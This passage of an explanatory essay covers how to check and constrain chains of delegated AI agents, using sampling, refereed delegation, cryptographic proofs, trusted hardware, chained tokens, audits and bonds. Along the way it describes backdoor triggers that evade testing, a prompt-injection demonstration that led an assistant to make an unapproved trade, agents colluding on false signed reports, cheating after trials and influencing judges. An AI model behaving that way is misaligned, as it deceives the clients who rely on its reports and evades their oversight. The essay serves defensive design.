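1 − (1 − f)^k.

Each check misses with probability 1 − f, and A finds nothing only if all k checks miss. If 20 of the 2,000 records are bad, f is 1%, and A has a 63% chance of finding at least one bad record with 100 checks and about a 95% chance with 300. The true figures are slightly higher because A never checks the same record twice. If 300 checks find nothing wrong, A can be fairly confident that less than 1% of the file is bad. At 10 cents each, the 300 checks cost $30, compared with $200 for checking the whole file.

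Sampling is much less likely to find a single planted record. If B has redirected one customer's parcels, 300 checks out of 2,000 find the false address only 15% of the time, and A would need 1,900 checks to reach 95%. B can redirect a parcel only by changing an address, so A can improve the odds by comparing the file with its backup and sampling only the addresses that changed. If B changed 400 addresses, 300 checks find the planted one 75% of the time. A could also check every changed address that belongs to a customer who orders expensive goods.

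A must draw the sample after B delivers the file, or B could do the chosen records properly and invent the rest. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a proposal for checking what data centres use their AI chips for, relies on the same order. The operator first commits to its records, and the inspectors then check only a random selection to keep costs low.

### Why tests miss backdoors

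Suppose B also delivers the script for next month's records, with a backdoor in it. Testing the script is harder than checking the file. A could check all 2,000 records in the file if it had to, but it can't test the script on every possible input, and B chooses which input sets off the backdoor. For example, the script might contact an outside server only when a customer's name is one particular string of ten letters. There are about 141 trillion such strings, so a billion random tests would have roughly a 1 in 141,000 chance of hitting the right one. Testing with real customers' names wouldn't help, because B would choose a name that no customer has. The trigger could also be a date that hasn't arrived yet.

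A could read the code, but a few malicious lines are easy to hide in a long script. It seems safer to run the script on an isolated machine with no internet connection, where a backdoor can't send the data anywhere. A could also accept only a file of proposed changes instead of a script, which is safer still.

### AI judges

Some questions, such as whether Jon Smith and John Smith are the same customer, have no answer that A can look up. A could ask another language model to judge B's decisions on these. A can afford to have that model read all 2,000 records, but then A has to trust the model's judgment.

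How far A can check finished work depends on the task. Mallick and colleagues' system became safer when a model checked the finished work. In Xiao and colleagues' customer-service test, a model judged every action and blocked so many that most permitted tasks failed. A judge like that would reject most honest work in a marketplace.

Judging a difficult answer also takes much of the ability needed to produce one. On JudgeBench, a 2024 test in which models had to pick the correct answer from two responses to hard questions, GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing. Today's models would presumably do much better, but no model can judge a fact it has no way of knowing. If B invents an address with a real street and a matching postcode, a judge without a current address list will see nothing wrong with it. A delegate may also try to influence the judge through the work it hands in.

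A can test a judge's accuracy on A's own kind of data. For example, A could take 200 records with known answers, introduce errors into 50, and count how many of the 50 the judge catches and how many of the other 150 it wrongly rejects. If the judge catches 45 of the 50, its true success rate on such errors probably lies between 78% and 97%. The judge may do worse on errors that A didn't think to include.

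An imperfect judge can still help A choose which records to check. Most of the records it flags may be fine, as with a monitor's alarms. But if it flags 117 records, including 18 of the 20 bad ones, a person who reviews them will find those 18, while checking 117 records at random would find about one.

### Repeated work and shared errors

A could also hire a second agent, D, to repeat the look-ups, and then compare the two files. This costs another fee and reveals only errors that B and D do not share.

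Suppose B and D each get 100 of the 2,000 addresses wrong. If their mistakes are independent, they will both be wrong on about five records, and they will seldom give the same wrong address for those. Comparing their files then exposes nearly every error. But if B and D run on the same model and make 60 identical mistakes, the comparison finds only 80 differing records and misses the 60 shared errors. A might even be reassured because the comparison found 80 problems.

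Different models can share errors too. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Some of that agreement is chance, because multiple-choice questions offer only a few wrong answers. An address can be wrong in far more ways, so the figure may not apply to A's job. The finding is still a good reason to choose a D whose owner, model and source of addresses all differ from B's.

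### Finding the liar with one honest provider

If B and D disagree, A still has to find out which of them is wrong. It could hire a third agent and take a vote, but voting works only if most of the agents are honest, and Sybil identities can easily outnumber the honest ones. In 2011, Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum proposed a better method called refereed delegation. It works for any fixed program and needs only one honest provider.

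Suppose B and D have both run the same matching program on the same records, in about a million small steps, and have returned different files. A acts as the referee:

1. A asks each of them for a digital fingerprint of the program's complete state after step 500,000.
2. If the fingerprints match, B and D still agreed at that point, so they diverged in the second half. If the fingerprints differ, they diverged in the first half.
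3. A asks again at the middle of the remaining half. Each round halves the range, so after 20 rounds a single step is left.
4. B and D agree on the state before this step and disagree on the state after it. A performs the step itself and sees whose result is wrong.

A therefore has to compute only one step out of a million. If B ran the program correctly, A's result will match B's wherever the search ends, so D cannot shift the blame to B.

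*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to machine learning. If two providers train the same model and get different results, the referee finds the training step at which they diverged, then the first operation within that step where their results differ, such as one matrix multiplication. Recomputing this operation takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. The procedure also works when the providers are only running a finished model.

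The main obstacle for Arun and colleagues was rounding. A computer rounds after every addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and different graphics processors add numbers in different orders. Two honest providers could therefore get different results, and the referee would find one of them at fault. Arun and colleagues wrote a software library that makes every processor add in the same order. With it, the language model Llama-3.1-8B took almost twice as long to answer on an A100 processor. Since two providers have to do the work, A would pay for about four times as much computing as one ordinary run requires. The library also works only for models that fit on a single graphics processor.

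The guarantee fails if B and D have the same owner, because they can return the same wrong file and leave A no disagreement to referee. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that if every provider is dishonest, the client accepts a wrong result. They add that two honest providers could suffer the same fault if, for example, both rent machines in the same data centre.

A more practical limit is that most of B's job isn't a fixed program. If B and D use different models or search different websites, they can both be honest and still return different files. A could use refereed delegation to find out which of them ran a duplicate-removal script correctly, but not which was right about the two Smiths.

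### What a cryptographic proof establishes

A doesn't need a second provider if B supplies a cryptographic proof. B first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that fixes a program without revealing it. B then proves that this program, given this input, produced this output. Lin and colleagues do this with a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which runs ordinary programs and turns each run into mathematical constraints that only a correct run can satisfy. A can check the proof without repeating the work or seeing the program.

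B could give a valid proof and still deliver wrong addresses, as with the five-year-old address list. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, add that a proof covers only what its designers wrote into it. If the designers left out the model's identity, B can run a cheaper model and still produce a valid proof.

The main objection to such proofs has long been the amount of computing they require. In 2025, Arun and colleagues estimated that producing a proof took at least 10,000 times as much computing as running the program. That figure has since fallen sharply for language models. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) took 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor to prove that a model with 32 billion parameters had processed 4,096 tokens. The proof took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and cost 6.4 cents.

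If B uses 500 tokens per record, the whole job takes a million tokens and requires 245 such proofs. Generating them would cost about $16 and take one processor more than six hours. A would have to download about 35 gigabytes of proofs and spend 78 minutes checking them on one processor core. This might be worthwhile for a job whose errors are expensive, but it is a lot for a $100 job when the proofs don't show that any address is correct.

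The table converts the reported results into tokens per second. The systems ran different models on different hardware, so the speeds are only roughly comparable.

| System | Model | Tokens proved per second | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 2.6 | Too slow for routine use |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 44 | About 19,000 proofs would reveal the model's weights |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B | 53 | Published by the vendor, without peer review |
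| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 111 | By default, a proof checks one token of the reply |

The figures for zkLLM and Attestable come from Xia and colleagues' survey. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, Attestable describes its benchmarks as alpha results. The FlashProve figure comes from Solberg's account of it as a competing system, which Anthropic developed. Llama 4 Maverick has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 16 billion for each token, so the result is less impressive than the model's size suggests. FlashProve keeps the weights secret, but Sable does not, so Sable is suitable only for models whose weights are already public.

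Reported proving times vary widely even for one system. Xia and colleagues found that zkLLM took 48 seconds to prove a run of Llama-2-7B on a 2,048-token prompt, while *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports 388 seconds for the same model. Differences in hardware and set-up presumably explain much of the gap.

An exact proof also requires a model whose results can be reproduced exactly. Solberg replaced the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, and the converted version chose the same next token as the original in 86.3% of positions. Two newer models, once converted, scored within two percentage points of their originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. But a provider that wants to prove its answers has to serve the converted model, and its customers have to accept it.

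*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* also proposes a method that needs less computation because it combines proofs with sampling. The provider commits to every intermediate value of the model's calculation, and the client checks only the values along a few paths through the network. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds, and the proof is 3.4 megabytes. One check may miss a small deviation, so the method suits a provider that answers many requests and would lose a lot if a client caught it cheating even once.

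### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment, an area of a processor that shields programs and data from the computer's owner, takes much less computation. When a program loads, the chip computes a fingerprint of it and signs the fingerprint with a key that the manufacturer built in. A checks the signature, confirms that the expected program is running, and only then sends the customer records in encrypted form. B's owner can't read them unless the program sends them out.

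For language models, Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a 4% to 8% loss of speed on Nvidia's H100 processors. On the newer B200, Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found a loss of 1% to 3% with carefully configured software and 30% to 40% with standard software. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, so the low figure may be a best case. Even a 40% loss is tiny compared with the computation that a full proof adds.

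In return, A has to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that nobody has tampered with the machine. The second assumption is hard to justify when the machine is in the office of B's owner, whom A distrusts, whereas a cryptographic proof remains valid whoever owns the machine. The *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* lists protection against physical access and compromised firmware (the chip's built-in software) as an open question.

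Neither method prevents prompt injection. B's registered program may run exactly as written, follow an instruction planted in a delivery note, and still produce a valid proof or signature.

### Testing which model a provider serves

B's owner might advertise an expensive model and run a cheap one. B may also be the victim, because many agents buy access to their model from another company and see only the text that comes back. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) gives examples from unofficial resellers, including one that charged the official price for GPT-5 but returned answers matching those of GLM-4-9B, a small model anyone can download.

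According to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), a test for such fraud should rarely accuse honest providers, rarely miss a substituted model, and keep working when the provider takes countermeasures. The first requirement is difficult to meet because honest providers run the same model with different settings, which change its answers.

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for whether a provider has substituted another model for the one it advertises, and the test allows for unusual settings. The tester sends 200 ordinary prompts and uses its own copy of the advertised model to calculate how unlikely that model would have been to write each answer. An unusual setting makes all the answers somewhat more or less likely, so the tester first corrects for the average. The tester then counts the answers that are still far too unlikely and suspects a substitute if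 there are more than an honest provider should produce.

In trials on 26 ordinary honest services, the test raised a false alarm at most 6.9% of the time. Mei and colleagues then simulated a provider that uses a substitute model for 10% of its answers. The table shows the test's detection rates for three of the substitutes for Qwen3.8-27B.

| Substitute | Short answers, 200 requests | Short answers, 400 requests | Long answers, 200 requests | Long answers, 400 requests |
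|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B from an outside provider | 33% | 62% | 69% | 93% |
| Qwen3.6-27B from its developer | 42% | 71% | 0% | 0% |

The test almost always detected a model from another family. The previous version of the same model was much harder to detect, and in one case sending more requests did not help. When Mei and colleagues required two earlier methods to tolerate the same range of honest settings, neither detected any of the 10% substitutions on short answers. One of these methods came from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025). Mei and colleagues adapted the earlier methods themselves, so an independent comparison would be useful.

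The test costs less than 16 cents in fees for 200 requests, but A can't use it on B. It flagged one honest provider in 79% of trials with short answers and 99% with long ones, because that provider added its own instructions to every prompt. Almost every agent does the same, so the test would probably flag an honest B as well. It is better suited to B's owner, who can test the company that supplies the model. The tester also needs a copy of the advertised model, which rules out models whose developers keep the weights secret.

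Detection is much easier when the provider cooperates. MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, lists a method, Activation-DiFR, in which the provider also supplies compact fingerprints of the model's internal values. The method distinguished a heavily compressed model from the original almost perfectly, using only two tokens of output. By contrast, Mei and colleagues' test rarely flagged services that used similarly compressed models when the answers were short.

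A dishonest provider may also recognise a test. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* warns that if test questions look unusual, the provider can send them to the advertised model and everything else to a cheaper one. Testing with ordinary prompts makes this harder. A provider could still serve the right model for each new customer's first few hundred requests, just as a delegate can do its trial tasks well and cheat later.

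A model may not always do its best work, even when it is the one advertised and comes from its own developer. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* discusses Claude Fable, whose June 2026 documentation stated that Anthropic would degrade the model's answers when a classifier detected that someone was using it to develop advanced language models. The user would get no warning when this happened. A tester who asked only about other subjects would not have discovered the problem.

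## Authority and monitoring along a chain of delegates

A can test B's file and compare B's log with records that B doesn't control, but it has much less evidence about C, with which it has no contract. B has a commercial reason to keep C secret, because a retailer that knew about C could hire it directly next time. Most of what A learns about C therefore comes from B. A still needs to limit what C can do with the retailer's data, find out about C's breaches, and have someone to claim against when a breach causes a loss.

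### Why each handover should narrow permission

B needs names and addresses to find duplicates, while C needs only addresses. The principle of least privilege therefore limits what B gives C, just as it limited what A gave B. If every agent passes on less than it received, an attacker who takes over the last agent in a long chain gains very little.

In practice, permissions often spread from one agent to the next. An article from O'Reilly, a technology publisher, describes a finance assistant that has permission to read a database of customer transactions and asks another agent to summarise some of them. The second agent then works with customer records, although nobody decided that it should. In another example, an agent passes revenue figures to a charting agent, which sends them to an outside service to draw the chart. Each step seems reasonable, but confidential figures have left the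 company without anyone's approval.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest separate rules for which permissions an agent may pass on. B may be good at cleaning records but bad at judging whether C is trustworthy. A could let B read the addresses but require an outside verifier to approve any agent B wants to share them with.

### What an ordinary OAuth token lacks

OAuth is a widely used standard for giving a program limited access to an account. An authorisation server issues a token, a piece of data that carries a fixed set of permissions. The program presents the token with each request. Anyone who holds an ordinary token can use it.

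Suppose B has a token for reading names and addresses and wants C to see only the addresses. *Control the Chain, Secure the System* (Kolhe, 2026) explains that B cannot restrict the token without going back to the authorisation server. That server belongs to the retailer, and C may be unknown to it. If B passes on its own token, C can read the names as well. If B gives C no token and sends it the data, the retailer's systems have no record of C.

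An ordinary token also doesn't show who delegated to whom, so when C presents B's token, nothing in it proves that the access came from A through B. An OAuth extension called token exchange helps, because the server can issue C a new token that lists the agents so far. But the IETF's *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), a draft proposal, points out that often only the issuer's policy stops a later agent from getting more access than an earlier one. Another company that receives the token cannot verify for itself that this limit was applied.

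### One token from A to C

Macaroons, a type of token that Arnar Birgisson and colleagues published in 2014, let a holder add limits without contacting the issuer. They use a scrambling function, H, that combines a secret with a piece of text and is practically impossible to reverse. If the server's secret key is k, then

s₀ = H(k, token number)

s₁ = H(s₀, "addresses only")

s₂ = H(s₁, "expires Friday at 6 p.m.").

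The token contains the list of limits but only the latest result. B receives s₀, adds "addresses only", and gives C the token with s₁. C can add the expiry time by computing s₂, but it can't remove "addresses only" because it can't compute s₀ from s₁. The server has k, so it can repeat the calculation and check that nobody has deleted a limit.

A macaroon proves that some holder added each limit, but not which holder. To record who delegated to whom, each agent can also add a signed link to the token that names the next agent's key. Suppose A leaves the 2,000 records on the retailer's server instead of sending B a copy. A signs a link for B, and B adds a link for C. The table shows what each link permits and what the server lets C do.

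| Term | A's link for B | B's link for C | What C can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | All 2,000 | Rows 1 to 500 | Rows 1 to 500 |
| Fields | Names and addresses | Addresses | Addresses |
| Actions | Read and propose corrections | Read | Read |
| Expiry | Friday, 6 p.m. | Sunday, 6 p.m. | Friday, 6 p.m. |
| Further handovers | One | None | None |

When C asks for the address in row 37, the server checks that A signed the link naming B's key, that B signed the link naming C's key, and that C signed the request. It then checks the request against both links. B tried to give C access until Sunday, but A's link expires on Friday, so C's access also ends on Friday. If C deletes B's link to reach the names, only A's link remains, and C can't use it without B's key. A can also see from the server's log that C exists.

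A token alone cannot enforce a limit on total spending. If A lets B spend $50 on look-ups, B could give C and another agent limits of $40 each. Each limit is below $50, but together they allow $80. The payment service therefore has to keep one running total of all spending that descends from A's link.

B can also bypass the system by reading the records itself and sending them to C, so that the server receives requests only from B. Chained tokens therefore help an honest B limit C's authority and protect A if somebody hijacks C, but they cannot force a dishonest B to reveal its sub-delegates.

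They also don't stop C from influencing B. Kolhe describes a demonstration by the security research group Unit 42 in which a financial assistant asked a research agent for market news. The reply contained hidden instructions, and the assistant bought ten shares without the user noticing. Kolhe partly blames a failure to narrow the research agent's permissions, but by Kolhe's account the assistant made the trade itself, so a narrower token for the research agent would not have prevented it. The assistant should have lacked permission to trade while it was gathering news, or needed a person's approval for each trade.

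### The state of the standards

Tomašev and colleagues propose tokens of this kind for agents, based on macaroons or a related format called Biscuits. Kolhe, who works for the identity provider Okta, wrote in March 2026 that no major identity provider supported either format natively.

Much of the current work adapts OAuth instead. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), written by people affiliated with Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI and Okta, among others, applies existing standards to agents without defining a new protocol. Another draft lets a company's identity provider issue a statement that names both a person and their agent, so that the agent can have fewer rights than the person. Help Net Security's *Traefik Labs brings independent verification to AI agent governance* (2026) describes a commercial product that uses this second draft.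 The draft suits a company that controls its own identity provider better than it suits a retailer that hires a stranger's agent.

Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, propose that users, agents and services each keep signed records under a shared trace number. The records cover what the user asked for, what an agent did, who delegated which authority to whom, and how permissions changed. No agent may remove or reorder earlier entries in the chain. In their example, a traveller asks for a cheap flight and gets a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. The traveller could use the linked records to find out whether their own agent, the booking agency's or the airline's made the mistake.

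The draft's sample records show how an auditor could use such a log. They are only illustrations, but they share a trace number, so they can be read as a single job. An agent creates a calendar entry at 10:00, two minutes before the user approves writing to the calendar. At 10:01 the agent gives a sub-agent permission to send e-mail, though no sample shows that the agent has this permission itself. An auditor would have to ask about both actions. A signed delegation record proves that a handover took place, but an auditor can tell whether it was allowed only by comparing it with the delegator's own authority at that moment.

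The Internet Engineering Task Force has been slow to take up the tracing of delegation among AI agents. Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, requested a session on it in May, and the organisation declined in July. Flanagan reports that the November meeting included a "birds of a feather" session on it, where participants discuss whether a subject deserves a working group but cannot adopt a standard.

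The proposal also faces practical difficulties. It relies on about ten existing or draft specifications, according to minutes of a June IETF meeting (IETF, 2026). On a mailing list, Sweeney (2026) asked how a chain would stay intact if some steps used cookies, API keys or home-made session tokens instead of OAuth. For the retailer, a single such step between B and C would leave a gap in the record.

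Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that a full chain conflicts with privacy because it reveals every agent that took part. They suggest replacing the chain with a code at the boundary between organisations. That would protect B's business secret, but A could no longer see for itself whether B and C have the same owner.

Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reports a World Bank specialist's assessment, in November 2026, that existing identity systems are strong at confirming who approved an action. The specialist said the means of confirming that the action falls within an agent's authority are still "to be built", and wants every grant of authority to record whether the agent may pass it on. In the United States, the standards institute NIST received about 650 responses to its paper on agent identity. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence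 will form the basis of AI agents* (2026) reports that more respondents wanted to develop existing standards than to replace them.

### Reports that pass through B

Even with good tokens, A needs to know how C behaves. Tomašev and colleagues propose attestation through the chain. B checks C's work and sends A a short signed report on its quality and the resources used. A monitors B's ability to monitor C instead of monitoring C directly, for example by requiring a trusted third party to certify B's checking procedure. When B delivers the finished job, it includes the signed attestations for C's part.

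A certificate shows that B can check C's work properly, but not that B did so this time. A can test whether B did by including 40 addresses whose correct form A already knows. Suppose six of these are wrong in the finished file, and B reports that C's accuracy is 99%. At that accuracy, the chance of six or more errors would be about three in a million. B has therefore checked badly, lied or introduced the errors itself.

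Reports become less dependable as the chain grows. Suppose C passes some look-ups to another agent, F, which copies the addresses and sells them. C has to notice and tell B, B has to tell A, and A has to receive and understand the report. If each of these three steps works with probability 0.9, independently of the others, A learns of the breach with probability 0.9³, or about 73%. For n independent steps that each work with probability p, the probability is pⁿ.

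| Reliability of each link | 1 link | 3 links | 5 links | 10 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 95% | 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| 99% | 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% |

If all the agents tend to miss the same breaches, A does somewhat better than the table shows, because their failures overlap instead of adding up. But assuming that reliability is fixed may be far too optimistic. Under the liability rule that Tomašev and colleagues propose, B must compensate A for C's failures. B therefore has a reason to check C carefully, but an equally good reason to hide any breaches it finds. A contract could discourage this concealment by charging B less for a breach it reports than for one A discovers.

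A should also require a report on every batch, even when nothing has gone wrong. If B reports only breaches, A can't tell a lost report from a job that went well. When reports are due every two hours, A can treat a missing one as a warning.

### Collusion and direct audits

The scheme fails if B and C collude. Suppose C sells the addresses and gives B half the money. B's report that C kept to the rules and C's own statement both have valid signatures, but both are false. The probability that B passes on a breach report is now zero, so the probability for the whole chain is also zero, however reliable the other links are. More signatures from B and C don't help. Kühlewind and Birkholz likewise concede that their records cannot expose operators who collude across all roles.

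A can restore some protection by auditing C directly and at random. The audits should look for breaches that leave no trace in the finished file, such as names that B sent to C or records that C passed on. A might examine what C received, where C stored it and whom C paid. A can find wrong addresses without an audit, by sampling the file.

Suppose an audit costs $15 and finds such a breach 90% of the time. If A audits a share q of its jobs and B's reports reveal a breach with probability r, A learns of the breach with probability

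1 − (1 − r) × (1 − 0.9q).

If B is honest, there are two links between C and A, so r is 0.9², or 81%. If B colludes, r is zero.

| Share of jobs audited | A learns of breach, honest B | A learns of breach, colluding B | Average cost per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 0% | $0 |
| 10% | 83% | 9% | $1.50 |
| 50% | 90% | 45% | $7.50 |
| All | 98% | 90% | $15 |

Auditing one job in ten adds little if B is honest, but it is A's only protection in the table if B colludes with C. A 9% chance of being caught may not deter a one-time theft. Audits work better against repeated cheating, because B and C would have an 85% chance of being caught within 20 jobs. This requires A or the market to be able to link those jobs to the same owners.

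The real chance of discovery would probably be lower, because colluding agents can prepare false records. A should wait until C has finished before choosing which job to audit, and then compare C's records with those of an outsider, such as the bank that handled C's payments.

Audits also require rights that A doesn't have by default. A's contract with B must require B to name C and to include an audit clause in B's contract with C. If B fears that A will hire C directly next time, an independent auditor could inspect C without revealing C's name to A. The auditor's fee might be too high for a $100 job, although a marketplace could spread the cost over many clients.

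### Liability firebreaks

A long chain also makes responsibility harder to enforce. The retailer's staff cannot reasonably investigate an agent four steps away that none of them chose. Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points in the chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down or stop and ask the human principal for renewed authority.

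B is already liable to A for C's work under the general rule. Before B hands over the work, the firebreak also requires it to either insure the retailer against C and any agents below C or wait until someone at the retailer approves the arrangement.

The insurance option covers losses only up to the amount B can pay. Suppose a leak of the customer list would cost the retailer $20,000, and there is a 2% chance that C causes one. The expected loss is $400, so an owner with enough money to cover the leak should raise B's price by at least $400 before accepting liability. If B has only $100 and its owner cannot be made to pay, B can lose no more than $100, and its expected loss is $2. If B and a solvent competitor each charge $100 for the work itself, B can promise full liability for a total of $102, while the competitor asks for $500. If A compares only prices and promises, it will choose B,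 even though B could not cover the loss from a leak.

Acceptance of liability should therefore count only if an identifiable owner, an insurer or locked money backs it. For this reason, Ramil and colleagues propose tying collateral to an agent's actions in advance. Tomašev and colleagues also point to AP2, a payment protocol in which a principal signs a mandate authorising an agent to spend up to a fixed amount. A $50 mandate limits what B and C can spend, but not the damage from a leak.

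An agent without assets should have to ask for approval before delegating. A workable rule might let B hire C without approval only if the money backing B would cover the worst loss C could cause. If the possible loss is $10 per full customer record, $100 would cover only ten records. B could share more records if it removed the names, which would reduce the possible loss.

Asking also has drawbacks. If the retailer runs 50 jobs a day with three handovers each, its staff will receive 150 requests a day. At two minutes each, answering them takes five hours, and people who answer so many requests tend to approve them without reading. Tomašev and colleagues warn about this fatigue and about putting people into a chain merely to take the blame. Someone who approves C without knowing what data it will receive has little real control. The request should at least identify C's owner, the data and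 the possible loss.

Courts may not apply such a rule as its designers intend. *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* notes that the large body of law on delegation was written with estate agents and other human representatives in mind.

### Revoking B's access must also stop C

Suppose A discovers that B has been selling data. Closing B's account is not enough if C still has a working token. B could tell C to stop, but a dishonest B has no reason to.

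The chained token solves part of this problem. C's token contains A's link for B, so the server can add that link to a revocation list and reject every token that includes it. This stops C and any agents below C, even if A has no record of them. If B had obtained a separate token for C, the server would need a record that the new token came from B's token. If B had given C an API key or a password, A would have to find and cancel it separately.

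The server must also check the list often enough. At ten records a second, C could read its 500 rows in 50 seconds, so a server that updates its list every five minutes might stop C too late. Biometric Update's *Nuggets, Innovation Labs advance governance for autonomous AI agents* describes software whose maker says it checks the delegation before every action, so a revoked agent stops at its next call. Checking every call gives the best protection, but work stops whenever the revocation service is unavailable, and tokens that a server can verify alone lose some of their advantage. These drawbacks seem acceptable for personal data.

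Revoking C's permission cannot retrieve what C has already copied, and it may interrupt honest work. If C has correctly completed 400 of its 500 look-ups, B still owes C for them, and A may want the results. A record of when the permission changed and when C made each request would show whether C kept making requests after its authority ended.

Tomašev and colleagues want access to be revoked automatically along the whole chain if an agent's reputation suddenly drops or a monitor detects suspicious behaviour. That would be fast, but attackers could exploit it. For a few cents, a competitor could post false reviews about B and shut down every job involving B or its sub-delegates. When an alarm is based on reputation alone, it would be safer to suspend access briefly while a person looks at the evidence.

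## Bonds, disputes and penalties for a breach

Revoking B's access prevents further damage, but B loses little if A has already paid. To give B a reason to keep the contract, A needs a penalty larger than B's gain from cheating, and a fair way to decide when B must pay it.

### How large the penalty must be

Suppose B can save $40 by inventing the 2,000 addresses instead of paying C two cents for each look-up. Call this gain g, the chance that A catches B p, and the amount B then loses F. Cheating earns B g and costs it pF on average, so B has a financial reason to stay honest only if

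pF > g.

If p is 20%, F must exceed $200, twice the price of the job. The economist Gary Becker used this kind of reasoning in 1968 to explain crime, and *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI systems.

| What B gains | Chance that A catches B | B's loss must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| $40 from inventing addresses | 50% | $80 |
| $40 from inventing addresses | 20% | $200 |
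| $40 from inventing addresses | 5% | $800 |
| $50 from selling 200 records | 20% | $250 |
| $500 from selling the whole list | 20% | $2,500 |

Few honest agents would risk $2,500 to earn $100, so A can protect the list better by splitting the records to reduce g than by raising F.

A can supply part of F by holding back the $100 fee until it has checked the file. The rest can come from a performance bond, which is money that B locks up before starting and loses if somebody establishes a breach. B's reputation also counts towards F, but it adds little where B's owner can buy a new name and good reviews for a few cents.

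Honest delegates can also lose money to penalties. If A wrongly convicts 5% of them and F is $200, each expects to lose $10 per job and has to charge more to cover it. Wrongful convictions also weaken the deterrent, because honesty no longer guarantees that B keeps its money. If A convicts 20% of cheats and 5% of honest delegates, honesty lowers B's risk by only 15 percentage points, and F must exceed $40 ÷ 0.15, or about $267. A $200 bond on top of the $100 fee would be enough, but it would raise an honest delegate's expected loss to $15.

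Better checking burdens honest delegates less than a larger bond does. If A caught half of the cheats and still wrongly convicted 5% of honest delegates, F would only have to exceed $89. Withholding the fee would then be enough, and B would not need a bond.

### What a bond can pay for

A bond can also compensate A, but only for losses that the parties can measure and cap in advance. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a system for agents that change databases, code or cloud settings. Suppose B has permission to edit a database and deletes too many rows. The contract states which data B may change, how to restore them, and how much B owes for each lost row and each minute of downtime. The software restores the backup first, and the bond pays for what is still missing, up to a cap. If the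 database provider signed the records of the damage, the claim can be settled without an arbitrator unless somebody challenges it. If only the operator's own software signed them, an arbitrator decides the claim.

The system excludes stolen data, public leaks, irreversible payments and damage to reputation, so such a bond would not compensate the retailer for a leaked customer list.

In simulated database jobs, the system reduced uncompensated losses by about half compared with one that only authorised actions and restored backups. An ordinary escrow service with the same payout rule did equally well, so the blockchain is useful mainly to parties that do not trust the same platform to hold the money and pay it out.

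A bond must also cover all of B's unfinished jobs together, for the same reason that a limit on trust must. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore admit a new job only if the locked money covers the combined maximum payouts of that job and all unfinished ones. In their test, a bond of ten times the maximum payout fully covered eight simultaneous failures but not sixteen.

### Why successful deterrence removes the reason to check

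The condition pF > g treats p as fixed, but A decides how often to check, which makes this what economists call an inspection game. Suppose a check costs $5 and always finds a breach if there is one, and A then recovers its $100 fee. If a share b of jobs contains a breach, a check recovers $100 × b on average, so A has a reason to check only if b is at least 5%. If penalties deterred every delegate, A would save money by no longer checking, and B could then cheat without being caught.

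The two sides' incentives balance when A checks just often enough to make cheating unprofitable and B cheats just often enough to make checking worthwhile. Ignoring the cost of false alarms, Agarwal and colleagues' formulas give

breach rate = cost of a check ÷ gain from a caught breach = $5 ÷ $100 = 5%

checking rate = g ÷ F = $40 ÷ $300 = 13%.

In this model, a larger bond lets A check less often but doesn't make B more honest. Doubling F halves the checking rate to about 7%, while the breach rate stays at 5%.

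*opML* (2024), a design for running machine learning with a blockchain, points out that a delegate can also stay just below the threshold. If B cheats on 4% of its jobs, a self-interested A never checks, so it never finds out. *It Takes Two* (2024) makes the more general point that as the share of cheats approaches zero, no limited reward for catching one can cover the cost of checking. If one job in a thousand contained a breach, a checker would need $5,000 for each breach it found.

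One remedy is for A to commit in advance to random audits. If A checks 14% of jobs whatever it expects to find, cheating costs B $42 on average and earns it $40. The audits cost A 70 cents per job, while a 5% breach rate would cost it about $5 per job. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) analyses this kind of commitment as "inspector leadership". However, once all its delegates behave, A has a reason to break its promise. To prevent this, A could pay an independent auditor in advance and let a public random number, published after delivery, decide which jobs the auditor examines.

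An independent auditor may also skip the work, since it would report "no breach found" for both an honest file and an unread one. The market can prevent this by planting known errors. If it plants one in 10% of the files and pays the auditor $50 for each one found, the average reward per file covers the $5 cost of checking it, even when no delegate cheats. The planted errors also show whether the auditor is checking the files, though each check still costs $5. They must look like real errors, or the auditor could search only for them.

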